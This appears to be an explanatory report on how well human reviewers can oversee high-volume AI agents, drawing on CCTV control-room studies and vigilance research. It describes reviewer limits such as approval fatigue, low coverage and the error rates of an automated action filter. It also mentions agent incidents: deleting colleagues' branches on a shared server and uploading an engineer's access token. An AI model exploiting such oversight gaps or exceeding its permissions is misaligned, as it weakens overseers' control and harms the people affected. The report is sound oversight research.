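# How much oversight human reviewers provide over high-volume AI agents: evidence from CCTV control rooms and human factors research

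## What human monitors do in camera rooms and over AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Human oversight means that people check those actions. Companies that deploy agents usually promise that a person can inspect the work and step in. How well this works depends on what that person can see and do in the time available, and researchers have only begun to measure this for AI agents. They have studied the same problem for much longer in the control rooms of camera surveillance systems, where a handful of people watch far more activity than they can take in.

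### Inside a control room

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras send their pictures to a private set of screens and recorders. A town-centre system typically sends the pictures to one room, where operators sit at a desk facing a wall of monitors. An operator can use a control panel to call up a single camera and, if the camera allows it, steer it.

Gill and Spriggs (2005), in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, evaluated 13 camera projects for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The projects mainly used fixed cameras, which always point one way, and pan-tilt-zoom cameras, which an operator can turn and zoom to follow somebody down a street. Operators found the fixed cameras dull, and the control rooms gave them less screen space. Between 13 and 17 fixed cameras shared each wall monitor, compared with two to five pan-tilt-zoom cameras in most systems. One room had 148 cameras and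 ten monitors. With this many cameras per monitor, a room has to split screens into small pictures, switch them between cameras, or leave some cameras off the wall.

*CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* describes three British control rooms where Norris and Armstrong shadowed 25 operators for 592 hours in 1995 and 1996. All three rooms ran day and night, in shifts of eight or twelve hours. A county town had over 100 cameras, but its main monitors generally displayed only the 25 or so that covered the town centre. A big-city system had 32 cameras and an inner-city high street had 16. Norris and Armstrong calculated that a system of 20 cameras, each producing 25 frames a second, generates about 43 million frames of video a day.

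The figure overstates the task because nobody looks at video frame by frame, but it does explain why operators choose what to watch. In *Surveying the Scene*, Luff and Heath (1999) found that staff in the London Underground's camera rooms actively surveyed the stations rather than watching passively. Similarly, operators in the Home Office projects themselves found 74 per cent of the incidents they monitored. The other 26 per cent came from outside the room, through the police or radio links to shops and pubs.

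Operators can respond to an incident only in limited ways. They can see the street but not hear it, and they cannot question anyone there. To have someone stopped, they must contact the police, and rooms differed in how they could do this. Nine of Gill and Spriggs's 13 rooms had a police radio, but in six of them operators could only listen. In the other three, they could also talk to officers on the street. The rest relied on a direct telephone line or the public emergency number. An operator without a two-way link described watching officers go after the wrong man: "We can watch them on the screen missing the right person".

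The findings above concern live watching, the only use of the cameras that can interrupt an event. The other use is searching the recordings afterwards. Every room recorded all its cameras around the clock, but six of the 13 had operators on duty for only part of the day and relied on recordings for the rest. Searching is easier than live watching in one respect, because the person searching usually knows that something happened, and roughly where and when. Gill and Spriggs report an average search time of 18 minutes on one digital system and 40 minutes on one that used tape. But the recording was no help if a steerable camera had been pointing the other way, and some cameras on an automatic tour turned away in the middle of an incident.

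Fixed cameras gave good evidence but poor live detection, so choosing between fixed and steerable cameras is partly a choice between the two. In three rooms, operators spotted 17 incidents live on fixed cameras over more than 108 hours, while rooms with steerable cameras averaged over 100 in 48 hours. The rooms covered different places, so camera type cannot explain the whole gap.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

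Most current agents run on a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A person can step in before an action, during the run, or after it.

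Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, shows all three. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on, a developer told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and a shared server usually holds many that belong to colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

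By default, Claude Code stops before it runs a command or changes a file and waits for the user's approval. A developer who sees a delete command can notice that it applies to a shared server and refuse it. The weakness of this approval gate is the number of requests. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 per cent of them, and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. The 93 per cent figure alone does not prove inattention, since a careful reviewer would also accept nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

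With live watching, the developer instead lets the agent run and follows its commands as they scroll past, ready to interrupt. Each action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. A delete command may finish in a second, so the developer would need to anticipate it, perhaps when the agent began listing branches on the server. People move from approval gates to live watching as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often.

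Developers can review an agent's code edits later because they keep code under version control, a system that stores every change so that anyone can read it and undo it. For this reason, the newer mode that Anthropic describes allows edits inside the project folder without checking them at the time. A developer can read them afterwards, often in a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main code. But later review comes too late to prevent incidents like the deleted branches, or another in Anthropic's log in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

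Later review also divides into two different jobs, checking the result and checking how the agent reached it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that tested agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered only by going through its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group and was right by luck.

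Checking the steps is slow, however. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it would take half an hour at an ordinary speed.

Passi and Singh categorize oversight a little differently. They place mandatory approval points mostly under live monitoring, and they treat "steering", which means setting limits and instructions before a run, as a separate form of oversight. Approval is worth separating from live monitoring because when the reviewer is busy or asleep, an agent waits at an approval point but carries on under live monitoring.

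### The volume of agent work

Agent activity is easiest to count in programming. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, logged 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was about six times March's number, and the share of all pull requests rose from 17 per cent to over 40 per cent. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that developers and their tools uploaded code to the site 17.9 billion times in a year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Both sets of figures come from GitHub, which published the annual count in *Octoverse* (2026).

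In September, agents started roughly 2,500 pull requests a minute. These are spread across GitHub's many users, so the total does not show that any particular team is overloaded. But the number rose sixfold in six months, far faster than any employer trains reviewers. Each pull request also results from a series of commands and file changes, which an approval gate or a live watcher would have to deal with one at a time. Reid and colleagues list failures to expect from systems of many agents, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

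In a camera room, activity appears on many channels at once. Nearly all of it is innocent, and the few people on duty must decide where to look before they know where the trouble is.

AI agents are easier to oversee than a street in some ways and harder in another. Software can pause an agent until a person approves its next action, whereas nobody on the street asks a control room operator's permission before acting. An agent's log can cover every command it ran, while a camera records only what it was pointed at. A reviewer can also question an agent, as an operator cannot question a passer-by, although Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its own reasons is often incomplete or wrong. But agents can act too quickly for a person to follow. A street fight lasts long enough for an operator to turn a camera towards it, while many of an agent's actions are over before a person has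 read the line announcing them.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Norris and Armstrong mention a youth crouching beside a parked car, who may be stealing the hubcaps but is most likely tying his shoelaces. The camera operator has to decide which from the picture. A reviewer faces the same problem when an agent issues a delete command, since the same line of text can be harmless cleanup or destructive depending on what the user wanted.

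Psychologists describe such decisions with signal detection theory, which sorts them by whether the event was a real problem and whether the watcher treated it as one. Noticing a real problem is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Treating a harmless event as a problem is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The base rate is the share of all events that are real problems.

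Two separate factors determine the counts. Sensitivity is how well the watcher can tell problems from harmless events, and the criterion is how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting. The invented figures below show the difference. Each reviewer checks the same 10,000 agent actions, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 per cent.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
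|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reports on slight evidence | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 |
| B, wants strong evidence | 73 | 27 | 99 | 9,801 |
| C, better at telling them apart | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at the task. A looks more vigilant because it has a lower criterion, so it catches 17 more harmful actions than B but also raises 396 more false alarms. C is better than both. Telling A or B to "be more careful" would not make them perform as well as C, because that takes better information, more skill or more time.

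The theory puts numbers on this. Let H be the hit rate (hits divided by all harmful events) and F the false alarm rate (false alarms divided by all harmless events). The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. On the usual assumption that the evidence from both kinds of event follows normal curves of equal width, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

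and the criterion is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The value of d′ is about 2.9 for A and B and about 3.6 for C. The value of c, which is higher when the watcher demands more evidence, is about 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B.

Neither formula includes the base rate, but it largely determines what a day's reports contain. Even at a base rate of 1 per cent, most of what A reports is harmless.

Automatic checkers also trade one kind of error for another. Anthropic tested a fast filter that decides whether to block an agent's action. It wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 dangerous ones. When a slower second check re-examined the actions the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent and misses rose to 17 per cent. By the formulas above, the second check raised both sensitivity and the criterion, though 52 cases are too few to estimate either very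 precisely.

Misses are the hardest of the four counts to obtain outside a test. A false alarm is discovered when somebody follows it up and finds nothing, but a miss usually goes unnoticed unless the harm comes to light later or someone planted the problem to test the watcher.

For a person to stop a harmful event, someone must look at it, notice that it is a problem and report it, and someone with the power to intervene must act in time. Each stage lowers the chance of success. The operators whom Norris and Armstrong shadowed could neither step in themselves nor order the police to. Norris (1997), in *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, counted 888 occasions in the three rooms when operators watched someone for more than a minute or took up a request from outside. The police sent officers to 45 of them and made arrests at 12. Many of the 888 were false alarms, so these figures do not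 give a failure rate. But the tape probably held enough evidence to justify an arrest in 21 of the 45 cases.

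## How much of the activity anyone looks at

An operator can notice a problem only if it appears on a picture they are looking at. Coverage, the share of all activity that a person looks at, therefore limits every later stage of oversight. A reviewer who looks at a random 5 per cent of what agents do can expect to find at most 5 per cent of the harm. To find more, they need a way to guess where the harm will be.

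### From frames to camera-hours

Norris and Armstrong's figure of 43 million frames a day for 20 cameras assumes 25 frames a second, the rate of European analogue television. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a survey of research on control room design, cites an American public transport guideline that accepts four frames a second for quiet pedestrian areas. At that rate, the 20 cameras would produce 6.9 million frames a day of the same activity.

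Most frames are also nearly identical to the one before. Someone who takes ten seconds to walk across a picture appears in 250 frames, and an operator needs only a glance to see that they are walking.

Camera-hours are a more useful unit. Twenty cameras produce 480 hours of pictures a day, and one operator's desk, staffed around the clock, supplies 24 hours of watching. If m operators share n cameras and each can properly watch k pictures at once, the share of camera-hours that somebody watches is at most

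C = mk / n.

For an operator who watches one picture at a time, that is 1/20, or 5 per cent. The uncertain quantity is k, which depends on the task. An operator following a suspect around a public space can concentrate on only one picture, according to the 2018 draft standard *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*. An operator generally monitoring empty corridors can watch more than one.

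Many rooms have far more than 20 cameras per person. *See no evil*, a review of the psychology of surveillance by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, cites a case in which one operator was responsible for up to 175. With 175 cameras, an operator watching one picture at a time would cover 0.6 per cent of the camera-hours.

In field notes from 592 hours of shadowing operators, Norris and Armstrong counted 888 occasions when an operator settled on something to watch, which they call targeted surveillances. That is a rough rate of one every 40 minutes per operator. The count leaves out quick glances, so operators must have seen more of the street than it suggests.

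### What happened when Newark added cameras

Police in Newark, New Jersey, installed a camera system that eventually reached 146 cameras. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that reviews crime programmes, dates the installation to four phases between March 2008 and April 2010. Two operators and a supervising sergeant worked every shift, which left 73 cameras per operator. An operator watching one picture at a time would cover 1.4 per cent of those cameras, and one watching nine would cover 12 per cent.

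Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014) report in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* that operators averaged 26.84 detections a week over the first 19 weeks and 2.11 after the system had grown to 146 cameras. Weekly detections fell by between 36 and 47 per cent with each additional phase of cameras. In their first year, 17.9 per cent of cameras produced no detections and 73.5 per cent produced five or fewer.

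In Newark, total detections fell, not just detections per camera, so thinly spread attention cannot be the whole explanation. If the two operators had ignored every new camera and kept watching the old ones, they should have gone on finding about 27 incidents a week. Something must have made them find or report fewer incidents than before.

The extra cameras could have done this by changing how operators worked. Hodgetts and colleagues point out that an operator who switches to a new view needs time to work out what is happening, so more switching leaves less time for useful watching. Schreibers and colleagues describe a room where three operators shared 1,100 views. The operators looked at each view briefly, and after calling the police about an incident they moved on without waiting for officers to arrive, because they felt they had left the other views for too long. The same survey cites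 a finding that operators with more than about 100 views stop searching and wait for someone to tell them where to look.

Novelty could also explain the fall in detections, since the job was newest in the first 19 weeks and the operators were more used to it in every later phase. The fall seems too large for the expansions alone to explain. If the first 19 weeks belong to the first phase, three further falls of 36 to 47 per cent would reduce detections from 26.84 a week to between four and seven, still well above 2.11.

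Slow police response probably mattered too. Newark's operators reported incidents through the same dispatch queue as emergency calls, and dispatchers sent cars to the most serious first. Operators told researchers that they often did not bother to report what they saw. One explained, "Because by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone". The detection figures leave out incidents that operators saw but did not report, so a fall in detections could reflect less watching, less reporting, or both. A slow queue could explain why detections were low, but it would explain why they fell only if the queue lengthened or operators learned over time that reporting was pointless.

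The enforcement figures show some sign of such learning. Police took action 9.47 times a week at first and 1.22 times a week later, but the share of detections they acted on rose from 35 to 58 per cent. One would expect this rise if operators had raised their criterion and reported only the clearer or more serious cases.

A drop in crime is a less likely cause. An evaluation of the first 73 cameras covered three kinds of crime and found a significant reduction only in car theft.

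*Is the Punishment More Certain?* (Piza, Caplan and Kennedy, 2014) attributes the decline to "surveillance barriers", meaning both the number of cameras and the dispatch queue. A later randomised trial in Newark changed both at once, so neither study can separate their effects. The Newark findings are good evidence that a control room can add cameras and end up detecting less, but weaker evidence of how much of the loss comes from the camera-to-operator ratio alone.

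### How many pictures one person can watch

Laboratory tests can vary the number of pictures people watch while keeping everything else constant. Tickner and Poulton (1973) had people watch several camera feeds from a prison and report suspicious events. Viewers detected 83 per cent of events on four monitors, 84 per cent on nine and 64 per cent on 16, according to *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2017).

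Stainer and colleagues tested 15 students by showing them one, four or nine photographs of city centres at a time. The display flickered between two versions for up to four and a half minutes. One object differed between the versions, such as a van or a chimney that disappeared, and the student had to find it.

The IAHSS Foundation's *Physical and Psychological Limitations* gives a third set of figures, which it credits to Donald. These are second-hand, so they deserve less weight.

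| Pictures shown at once | Prison camera feeds (1973) | City photographs (2017) | Figures credited to Donald |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 99% | 85% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| 6 | – | – | 58% |
| 9 | 84% | 73% | 53% |
| 16 | 64% | – | – |

In all three sets of results, viewers noticed a smaller share as the number of pictures rose, but the decline started at different points. With nine pictures, they noticed between 53 and 84 per cent. The photograph test was easier than watching a street camera in one respect, because the same change kept repeating until the student found it or ran out of time. After 100 seconds, students had found nearly all the changes in single photographs, about 70 per cent in sets of four and about half in sets of nine. A theft in front of a camera happens only once and may be over in less time.

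An operator who watches more screens can catch more incidents in total while missing a larger share of those on screen. Suppose a building has 16 cameras and trouble is equally likely on each. On the 1973 figures, an operator who watches only nine of them catches 84 per cent of the trouble on those nine, which is 47 per cent of the total. An operator who watches all 16 catches 64 per cent. In Donald's figures, the share missed and the number caught also both increase with the number of screens, up to nine. These results would not lead us to expect the collapse in Newark's total, which is another reason to think that operators there changed what they searched for or reported. Unlike an operator on a quiet night, viewers in a laboratory also know that something is going to happen.

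The 1973 result suggests that k is roughly ten, since catching 64 per cent of events on 16 screens is equivalent to catching every event on about ten. At that rate, two viewers would cover 14 per cent of Newark's cameras, but the 1973 conditions were much easier than a real shift.

Stainer and colleagues then tested why more pictures make the task harder. Enlarging a photograph to four times its area made no difference, and neither did cutting it into four separate windows. Students found every change when they saw only the quarter of the scene that contained it, compared with about 92 per cent when they had to search the whole scene. The difficulty therefore depended on how much there was to look through and little on the number of frames, so one crowded picture may be as hard for an operator to monitor as several empty ones.

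In another experiment, a grey rectangle marked the photograph that would change for half a second before the trial began. Students then found every change before time ran out, whether the display held one photograph or nine. Most of the difficulty of a large display seems to come from not knowing where to look. Students also noticed the removal of an important object from one of nine photographs faster than the removal of a minor object from one of four.

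Studies of working operators are fewer and smaller. Schreibers and colleagues describe a trial in which ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder of a road. The operators found the objects more reliably, but somewhat more slowly, when they checked one picture at a time than when they saw four together on a screen. The survey draws on field experiments of this kind to set a limit of nine pictures when there is a lot of movement and 16 when there is little. The 2018 draft standard keeps the limit of 16 but raises the limit for busy pictures, such as those of a crowded airport departure lounge, to 12. These limits are rules of thumb, and Schreibers and colleagues complain that reports of the experiments often leave out screen size, picture size and viewing distance.

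### What operators choose to watch

Real operators have no grey rectangle to show them where the trouble is. Norris and Armstrong mention that operators could choose whom to watch at random, which would give everyone on the street the same small chance of being watched. The operators they shadowed instead used working rules about who looked like a criminal.

Norris and Armstrong sorted the targeted surveillances by reason. Thirty per cent concerned crime and 22 per cent disorder. The largest group, 36 per cent, had "no obvious reason", meaning that nothing in the person's behaviour pointed to trouble and the operator did not know them as an offender. The group was this large even though the definition of crime-related surveillance was broad enough to include watching anyone crouching beside a car. Operators watched 24 per cent of the people because of what they were doing, and 31 per cent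 only because they belonged to a particular social group.

Men made up 93 per cent of the people operators picked out. Teenagers made up 39 per cent, about twice their share of the population, and black people's share of targets was between one and a half and two and a half times their share of the population. Operators had no obvious reason for 65 per cent of their surveillances of teenagers, compared with 21 per cent for people over 30. The figure was 68 per cent for black people and 35 per cent for white people.

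This was discriminatory, and it also took up the operators' attention. In one case an operator saw four boys aged between 10 and 12 go into a toy shop and decided they were about to steal something. He and a colleague trained two cameras on the door and the street outside for six minutes. The boys came out slowly with nothing in their hands, and the operators followed them through the town, looking for bulges in their clothes. In another case, an operator kept a camera on a group of black teenagers for 30 minutes while they talked, flirted and occasionally danced near some bus stops.

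Arrests suggest that the operators' rules predicted crime poorly. Teenagers accounted for 39 per cent of surveillance but 18 per cent of the people arrested, though there were too few arrests for this to prove much. The rules also led operators to almost ignore whole categories of harm. In nearly 600 hours, they watched a woman for her own protection only once, as she walked to and from a cash machine.

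Managers can further narrow what operators watch. In the inner-city room, which had the smallest and seemingly most manageable of the three systems, the police officer who set up the scheme told both shifts to give priority to black youths, drug dealing and street robbery. Operators concentrated on one junction with a row of bus stops and left most of the 16 cameras, which covered the general shopping area, practically unmonitored.

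Gill and Spriggs found a similar imbalance between places. Eleven of the 14 camera systems they studied shared a control room with cameras from other areas, and busy town centres dominated the operators' attention. One housing estate had 12 cameras, 13 per cent of those in its room, but only 7 per cent of the incidents that operators monitored. Operators found the quiet areas duller to watch and knew less about their layout and crime problems, and the radio links to shops and pubs kept drawing their attention back to the centre. In two cases the quiet area had its own desk, but nobody sat there when the room was short of staff.

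A steerable camera only gets a close view of an incident if somebody is steering it, so the places operators watched least live also had the poorest recordings. One operator thought this neglect was acceptable because the cameras "are always recorded".

The 7 per cent figure could mean that the estate had fewer incidents per camera or that operators missed more of them. Most evidence about where trouble occurs has the same ambiguity. Operators who decide where to look based on past detections cannot tell which explanation is right, because they find incidents mainly in the places they already watch. Reviewers of AI agents could have the same problem if they concentrate on agents or tasks that have caused trouble before. Because an agent's log can cover its whole run, reviewers can easily check by spending part of their time on randomly chosen runs and comparing what they find there with what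 they find in the runs they target.

Better information helps operators choose what to watch. In three of Gill and Spriggs's rooms, police officers worked some of the shifts, and operators valued having them there. One said that an officer had pointed out the bench where the pimps sat, and that without this "we could just think they were anybody". Experienced operators also seem to largely ignore the wall of screens. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a study in which trained operators spent more time on a single picture of their own choosing than on the multi-picture display. This makes sense for someone who is good at predicting where crime will happen, but it makes the number of pictures on the wall a poor measure of how many anyone is watching.

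A control room's coverage depends on who is on shift as well as on its camera-to-operator ratio. *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion* (Piza and Moton, 2023) analysed observations of Newark's CCTV operators to see what affected how long they watched a target and whether they reported an incident. The operator's rank and gender made a difference, as did whether the camera covered a commercial area, whether something blocked its view, and whether the operator already knew the person as a suspect.

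### How many agents one person can check

Researchers who study the supervision of robots have a formula for how many machines one person can handle, which they call the fan-out. Let NT, the neglect time, be how long a machine can run acceptably with nobody attending to it, and let IT, the interaction time, be how long each check takes. Then

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

After checking one machine, the person has NT minutes before it needs them again. If each check takes IT minutes, they can check NT / IT other machines in that time, so they can oversee NT / IT + 1 machines in total.

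Suppose a developer can leave a coding agent alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes to read its work and give it the next instruction. The fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five agents. The table gives this case and three others, all with invented times.

| Way of working | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each batch of work | 20 min | 5 min | 5 |
| The same, plus 2 minutes to recall the task | 20 min | 7 min | 3.9 |
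| Approves each command after a glance | 30 s | 5 s | 7 |
| Approves each command after reading it properly | 30 s | 30 s | 2 |

The last two rows show that a developer can go from two agents to seven simply by reading less. The formula counts both as adequate supervision because it doesn't measure what the checks catch. To assess oversight, it is more informative to start with the number of agents and calculate how long each check can last, which is NT / (N − 1) for N agents. At Newark's ratio of 73 to one and a neglect time of 20 minutes, a reviewer would have 17 seconds for each agent, enough to read about 70 of the 7,230 words in the trivia-question log that Passi and Singh describe.

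Even as a measure of workload, the fan-out overstates how many agents one person can supervise. It holds only if the checks fall due one after another. When three agents finish together, two have to wait. The fan-out also leaves no spare time in the working day. The 2018 draft standard for camera rooms advises planning for a 75 per cent workload, to leave time for rest and emergencies. On that basis, the developer in the first row could supervise three or four agents instead of five.

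Neglect time is the hardest quantity to transfer from robots to AI agents. A robot left alone too long will often stop or wander off course, and its supervisor can measure how long that usually takes. A coding agent may appear to be working well and then delete a colleague's branches a second after the developer looks away. If the developer relies on watching live to prevent this, the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one, meaning the developer can supervise only one agent. With an approval gate, the agent waits for the developer, so neglect delays the work without causing damage.

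Neglect time also depends on the agent's permissions. A developer can leave an agent alone for an hour if it can only edit files under version control, because they can undo any mistakes afterwards. It would be much riskier for the same developer to leave the same agent alone for an hour if it could also delete branches on a shared server.

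## Why watchers miss what is in front of them

An operator can have the right camera on the screen and still miss the theft it shows. Psychologists have found two general reasons for this. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer problems, or detect them more slowly, the longer they watch. It mainly concerns continuous watching. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. It applies to any search for rare items, including a search through text.

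### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate but missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

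Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. There were 12 skips in every 20 minutes (1,200 steps), a base rate of 1 per cent. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

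Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but people who took a break recovered fully. Shalev calls the fall drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, then a slower decline over the rest of the two-hour session.

Other laboratories found falls of a similar size or larger. Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, they fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50. So even fresh watchers missed between 15 and 33 per cent of the signals, at least as many as the later decline added.

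Mackworth also tried to restore people's attention during the two hours. In one version, watchers waited for a telephone call, and after an hour a caller encouraged them to try harder. Detection rose sharply. In another, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and watchers were told to be on high alert while it was there, but this made no difference. The telephone call both encouraged and interrupted the watchers, so that result alone doesn't show which helped. The failure of the danger-zone instructions suggests it was the interruption.

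Telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline. Camera operators rarely get this benefit, because they seldom find out what they missed.

### Which tasks show the largest decline

An important factor in whether watchers miss a signal is the event rate, which is how often something appears that they have to judge, whether or not it is a real problem. Another is whether they have to rely on memory. In a simultaneous task, everything needed to recognise a signal is present at once, such as a row of disks in which one is larger than the others. In a successive task, the watcher has to compare each item with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone.

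Raja Parasuraman tested both factors in 1979 by playing people sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. Klein and Feltmate report that people detected fewer signals as the 45 minutes went on, in all four combinations of task and rate. Sensitivity, or how well people could tell signals from other sounds, fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

See and colleagues (1995) then combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the ordinary variation in scores. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss. They concluded that watchers lose sensitivity in many more kinds of task than earlier reviewers had thought.

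The event rate mattered much more in some tasks than in others. In successive tasks with a simple physical difference, such as brightness, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. In simultaneous tasks with letters, digits or other symbols, it rose to about 0.5. In successive tasks with symbols, a faster rate made the loss slightly smaller. Reviewers who compare an agent's commands with a remembered instruction are doing this last kind of task, so results from tasks with flashing lights may be a poor guide to how speed affects them.

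Signals are also easier to miss when they are brief, or when the watcher does not know when or where they will appear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a finding that detection improves as a signal lasts longer, up to about four seconds. A command that scrolls past a live watcher in one second is visible for less time than that. When signals can appear in several places, people favour the parts of the display where signals are most likely, much as camera operators favour busy town centres.

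### Three ways to lose the same ten hits

A fall in hits alone does not show what has gone wrong with the watcher. Suppose a reviewer starts a shift like Reviewer A in the earlier example, catching 90 of 100 harmful actions and raising 495 false alarms on 9,900 harmless ones. Two hours later, the reviewer catches only 80 of 100 harmful actions. The table shows three ways this could happen, with d′ and c calculated by the formulas given earlier.

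| State of the reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 90 | 495 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Wants stronger evidence | 80 | 184 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Tells harmful from harmless less well | 80 | 1,130 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Stops looking for a ninth of the actions | 80 | 440 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

A stricter criterion cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds, so a manager who saw only the false alarms would think the reviewer had improved. A loss of sensitivity more than doubles false alarms. Lapses, in which the reviewer stops looking for a while, reduce hits and false alarms in the same proportion. Applying the formulas to lapses wrongly gives a mixture of the other two changes, because the formulas are valid only if the reviewer considered every action.

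In most experiments, false alarms fall along with hits, which points to a stricter criterion or to lapses. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the research in 1977 and found that watchers consistently became stricter, which often explained the whole decline. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

This conflicts with See and colleagues' 1995 result, perhaps partly because of how researchers measure sensitivity. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If people then become more reluctant to report a signal, their hits can fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so the formulas show a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

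Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) tested this by having people watch a series of words and respond to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which were easier to confuse with the targets and produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to only these similar words, people had become stricter about responding but no worse at telling the two apart.

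Other researchers replied that this argument ignores much of the older evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree. McCarley and Yamani (2021) instead measured how detection changed with signal strength, and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses together. But when another team applied that method to a large set of earlier data, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. The evidence for a stricter criterion is therefore strong, but researchers still dispute the size of any true loss of sensitivity.

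One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the signals are. At first they expect too many signals and report more than there are. As the watch goes on, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this. If he is right, some of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing over a session.

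### Tired or bored

Psychologists disagree about why attention fails. According to resource theory, watching draws on a limited supply of mental capacity, and continuous watching uses it up faster than it can recover. The rival account is that watching is too undemanding to hold people's attention, so they start thinking about something else.

Resource theory correctly predicts that performance will suffer more on harder tasks. Successive tasks should use more capacity than simultaneous ones because they require memory. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites studies in which a faster event rate, irregular timing and uncertainty about where signals would appear each reduced performance more on successive tasks than on simultaneous ones.

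People also find watching hard work. They rate its mental workload above that of mental arithmetic, and in one study their reported fatigue rose by 120 per cent during a 40-minute watch. Another study found raised levels of stress hormones. These results do not show that watchers have run out of some mental resource, because trying to concentrate on something dull could be just as tiring.

The underload account explains the effect of Mackworth's telephone call more easily than resource theory does, since a short message should not restore depleted resources. Ariga and Lleras (2011) similarly found that brief and rare switches to another task could prevent the decline. In an older experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, although resource theory could also explain this result if the interruption served as a rest.

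The evidence of lapses is also consistent with mind-wandering, which would make someone miss signals but not raise false alarms. But lapses can have other causes, such as nodding off for a moment after going without sleep.

Boredom does not seem to be the only reason watchers' performance declines, because a more demanding display does not always help. Adams and colleagues had people watch between six and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline. But Jerison (1963) gave people three displays and found that their performance declined faster, starting with the first signal. Later work suggests that some extra mental demand helps, but that the best level is fairly low and the decline returns beyond it.

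Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015, in which the supply of attention stays constant but people lose control over where it goes. Over time, more of it shifts from the task to their own thoughts. This explains why watching can be effortful and still leave people prone to mind-wandering. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case, and the conflicting results on complex displays support their doubt.

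### Does the decline happen in real work?

Watching a pointer on a blank dial in a laboratory is very different from working in a control room. Laboratory volunteers have nothing at stake and nothing else to do, while a camera operator can steer cameras, answer the radio and talk to colleagues. Researchers made some laboratory tasks even less realistic by adapting them to signal detection theory, which requires a reasonable number of false alarms. People watching for rare signals make very few. Jerison objected in 1977 that designing tasks to produce more false alarms might remove what made watching worth studying.

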